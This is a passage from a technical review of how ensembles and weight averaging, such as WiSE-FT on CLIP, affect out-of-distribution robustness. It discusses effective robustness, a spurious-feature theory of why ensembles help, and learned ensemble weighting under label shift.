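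$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Averaging the two models' weights produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, weight averaging is equivalent to averaging the two models' scores, because the scores are linear in that layer's weights. The two procedures differ if fine-tuning changes the whole network.

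The next table shows results for a large CLIP model with $\alpha = 0.5$. The last column is an estimate of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, based on Baek and colleagues' trend line for that test set. The "five shifts" are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | ImageNetV2 | Estimated $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
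| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | +5.8 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% | +0.6 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | +0.3 |
| Average, last layer | 83.7% | 75.9% | 76.3% | +3.1 |
| Average, whole network | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | +2.2 |

The averaged whole network is more accurate than both of its members on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets. Its lead over the better member ranges from 0.4 points on ImageNet-R to 3.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Yet on ImageNetV2 its effective robustness is well below the zero-shot model's. Averaging kept some of the effective robustness that the zero-shot model already had, while raising ID accuracy by ten points.

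Effective robustness is a poor guide to whether such a combination is useful. Picking the zero-shot or the fully fine-tuned model at random for each image would give expected accuracies halfway between those of the two models, 81.4% on ImageNet and 73.7% on ImageNetV2. This procedure would have about 3.3 points of effective robustness, more than either averaged model, even though both averaged models are more accurate on both test sets.

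A better comparison is with single networks fine-tuned from the same CLIP model. Because they share the averaged network's training data, this comparison avoids most of the inflation that comes from measuring CLIP's ID accuracy on ImageNet alone. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, training length and other settings of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. None of these changes produced a single model that matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy. The only method that matched them was a running average of the network's weights during training.

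*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) later gave figures for this comparison on ViT-B/16. A single network fine-tuned with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, scored 83.0% on ImageNet and averaged 56.8% on the five shifts. WiSE-FT scored 81.7% and 63.0%. The single network was therefore 1.3 points more accurate ID but 6.2 points less accurate OOD. This is strong evidence that averaging can beat ordinary fine-tuning at similar ID accuracy, but only when one of the models is a robust zero-shot model. An average of two fine-tuned networks would be a useful further control.

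Adding a zero-shot model can improve performance under shift even when that model is inaccurate. On shifted satellite and wildlife images (FMoW-WILDS and iWildCam-WILDS), the zero-shot model scored below 30%, but adding it improved the fine-tuned model's performance by 3.5 and 6.2 points. ID performance fell by at most 0.3 points, so a gain in ID accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The gains on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 were smaller, at 1.7 and 2.1 points.

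Differences in confidence may explain part of the benefit of averaging a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores, and compared the zero-shot model with a version that had only its last layer fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had the larger gap under shift. When the two disagreed, the average therefore tended to follow the model better suited to the data. ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, was an exception among the shifted datasets, because the average followed the fine-tuned model more often there.

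It is less clear whether averaging weights is better than averaging predictions. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight averaging did better under shift. With ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT averaged 68.5% over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while Kumar and colleagues got 67.6% by averaging predictions without calibration. But their fine-tuned member averaged only 54.8% on these sets, compared with 60.9% for the one in WiSE-FT, which could easily account for the 0.9-point difference.

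Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 33 interpolations between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP networks, from three architectures, to look for properties that might explain these models' robustness. One test gradually replaces the strength of each spatial frequency in an image with that of another image, but keeps the phases, which carry edges and shapes. A person can still recognize the object, so a robust model should keep its prediction through more of the replacement.

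Measures of this kind explained the interpolated models' effective robustness better than ID accuracy did, but across all the models and shifts in the study, no measure consistently explained it best, or even well. The result is also only a correlation, so the measures might reflect how much of the zero-shot model remains in each interpolation rather than what makes that model robust.

### How different misleading clues can cancel

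Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT correctly classified many images that both of its members got wrong. Choosing the better member for each image could not achieve this. They argue that this happens because the members rely on different spurious features, which predict the class in training but not under shift.

In their simplest example, the classes are dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background. The other uses shape and fur. A test photograph then shows a brown dog on grass:

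| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right because the shape supports the correct class in both, while the background and fur support different wrong classes. If both models had relied on the background, averaging would not have helped.

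The same idea works with more features. Suppose each member uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, and no two members share a feature. Each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. Under shift, each spurious feature loses its link to the true class with probability $p$ and then indicates one of the three classes at random. It therefore indicates any particular wrong class with probability $p/3$.

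A single member is wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, the true class ties with a wrong one, and the member is wrong half the time. This case has probability $6(p/3)^3$. The error rates, ignoring a little noise, are

$$\text{member: } \frac{5p^3}{27}, \qquad \text{ensemble: } \frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

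At $p = 0.9$, the error rates are 13.5% for a member and 2.7% for the ensemble. Lin and colleagues give $p^3/9$ for the member, or 8.1%. This seems to be a mistake, because their ensemble formula counts ties as half an error, and the same rule gives $5p^3/27$ for a member. The correction makes the ensemble's advantage larger.

In this theory, every model has an ID accuracy close to 100%, so the ensemble's gain under shift does not come from higher ID accuracy. But a single model that used all ten features would give almost exactly the same scores as the ensemble. The ensemble's advantage over single models therefore depends on each network learning only a limited number of features. A larger network that learned the features the small ones miss would get the same benefit.

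Lin and colleagues tested the idea on MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches added to each image. Each patch predicts the digit perfectly in training but less reliably in testing. They trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights. In the mildest shift they report, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. In the most severe, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. When there was only one coloured clue, both networks learned it, so averaging them gained little.

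This suggests that different random starting weights alone can make members rely on different clues when the data contains many. But the dataset is artificial, and the comparison is only between an ensemble and its members. On ordinary images, Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble and a larger network mostly improved on the same examples, which makes it less likely that the ensemble was using clues the larger network had missed.

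A badly chosen member can cancel the benefit. In the general version of the theory, OOD accuracy increases with

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $n_v$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of reliable and spurious features. A model with 5 reliable and 20 spurious features has $t = 1.57$ at $p = 0.9$. Adding a similar model with entirely different features raises this to 2.21. Adding one with 20 new spurious features and no reliable ones lowers it to 1.42, so the ensemble does worse than the original model alone.

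The theory also suggests why weight averaging might beat prediction averaging. In this model, a feature that both members use counts twice under prediction averaging and four times under weight averaging. The higher count helps if the shared features are mostly reliable and hurts if they are mostly spurious. If the members share no features, the two methods give the same predictions.

Confidence matters here, as it does for calibrated ensembles, because if one member is much more confident than the other, its misleading clues dominate the combined prediction. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models were highly overconfident under shift. To discourage this, they fine-tuned the network with Mixup and label smoothing before averaging it with the zero-shot model. This left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged from ordinary WiSE-FT (81.6% instead of 81.7%) but raised mean accuracy on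 the five shifts from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging nearly matched this result, which suggests that better-balanced confidence was the main cause.

### Different training methods and training for disagreement

Averaging networks trained by very different methods can produce unusually large gains in accuracy. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) combined two models that each scored 76.5% on ImageNet into an ensemble that scored 83.4%. By contrast, in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiment, an ensemble of five networks that differed only in their random seeds gained about three points over a single network.

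Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the more two models' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were, and each model did better on different parts of the data. Adding even a much less accurate model to a strong one could improve accuracy. This supports the view that useful diversity comes more from what the members learn than from rewarding them for disagreeing.

A large gain in ID accuracy makes effective robustness harder to demonstrate. For a rise from 76.5% to 83.4% on ImageNet, Baek and colleagues' trend line predicts a rise of about eight points on ImageNetV2, so only a larger gain would count as effective robustness. The members' training data matters too. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues varied the datasets as well as the training methods, so some of their ensembles may benefit from data that the usual baseline models were not trained on.

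One result cited by Wortsman and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of different data. Ensembles of models pretrained on different datasets were 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate on four ImageNet shifts than a similarly sized ensemble of 15 models trained on one dataset. Both are ensembles, so averaging alone can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a single network trained on all the data would have achieved.

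Members can also be trained to agree on labelled images but disagree on unlabelled images from the shifted data. If several features predict the labels equally well, this training encourages members to rely on different ones. It doesn't reward disagreement on images that the members already classify correctly, which was part of the problem in Abe and colleagues' 2023 experiments. But some members may learn a feature that misleads them on the shifted data, so averaging all the members can be worse than selecting the best one.

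A fair test of this strategy would give a single network the same unlabelled images, because the self-training results show that a single network can sometimes use unlabelled data well enough to match an ensemble.

### Learned weights in newer ensembles

In 2025 and 2026, researchers focused more on how much weight each member should get. In Zhou and colleagues' Asymmetric Duos, the two members can differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size. One of the large networks was pretrained on two billion captioned images from LAION, while many of the small ones are standard ImageNet models. In one experiment, the large model was made by averaging the weights of networks chosen from 32 fine-tuning runs, and adding a small partner still improved accuracy.

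Learning the weights from ID validation data keeps a weak member from doing much harm on ID data, but doesn't ensure this under shift. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, weights tuned for ID accuracy often favoured the less robust member. This problem may be less common in Duos, because their weights are tuned for likelihood instead of accuracy and their small member is usually the weaker one on both kinds of data. Zhou and colleagues also find gains on iWildCam images from new cameras, but they again compare only with the large member and don't correct for ID accuracy.

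Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose weights with distribution shift in mind. Their ensemble combines the predictions of eight language models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. They consider label shift, in which the classes become more or less common. Let $R(w,q)$ be the ensemble's average Brier score with weights $w$ when the classes occur in proportions $q$, and let $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the usual proportions. For a target score $\tau$, the ensemble's fragility is the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ such that

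$$R(w,q) \le \tau + \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, q_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the class proportions have moved. Fragility is therefore a limit on how fast the ensemble can get worse as the proportions move further, and the method chooses the weights that minimize this limit.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and the target is a Brier score of 0.6 or lower. One set of weights gives scores of 0.2 on the first class and 0.8 on the second, for an average of 0.50. Another gives 0.50 and 0.55, for an average of 0.525. The first set is better on familiar data, but it misses the target once the second class makes up more than two thirds of the cases. The second set meets the target for any mix of the two classes, so its fragility is zero and the method selects it.

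Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews (SST-5) and questions sorted by type (TREC). In the most extreme shift, every test item belonged to the class that the eight models found hardest:

| Way of choosing weights | SST-5 | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Lowest average error on familiar data | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Best worst case (distributionally robust optimization) | 32.5% | 69.9% |
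| Lowest fragility | 36.3% | 72.0% |

These gains are large, but the test closely matches the kind of shift the method is designed for. Accuracy in this test is accuracy on one class, so an ensemble can improve it by predicting that class more often, which lowers accuracy on the other classes. Indeed, loosening the target on SST-5 raised accuracy under severe shift, up to a point, but lowered it on unshifted data.

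The improvements were smaller on naturally occurring shifts. On news headlines from later years (HuffPost), the ensemble scored 78.8%, compared with 78.4% for the next-best weighting and 78.2% for the best single model. On online comments (CivilComments), it scored 72.1%, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. Its lowest accuracy on any demographic group was 59.7%, two percentage points above that of the next-best weighting.

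The study shows that weights chosen for stability can outperform equal weights under severe label shift. It doesn't control for in-distribution accuracy or fit a trend line, and it chooses the best single model for comparison from only the eight ensemble members. A larger language model with the same in-distribution accuracy as the ensemble might do as well under shift. The eight models come from different developers and have different training data, so a fair trend line would be harder to construct than for networks trained only on ImageNet.
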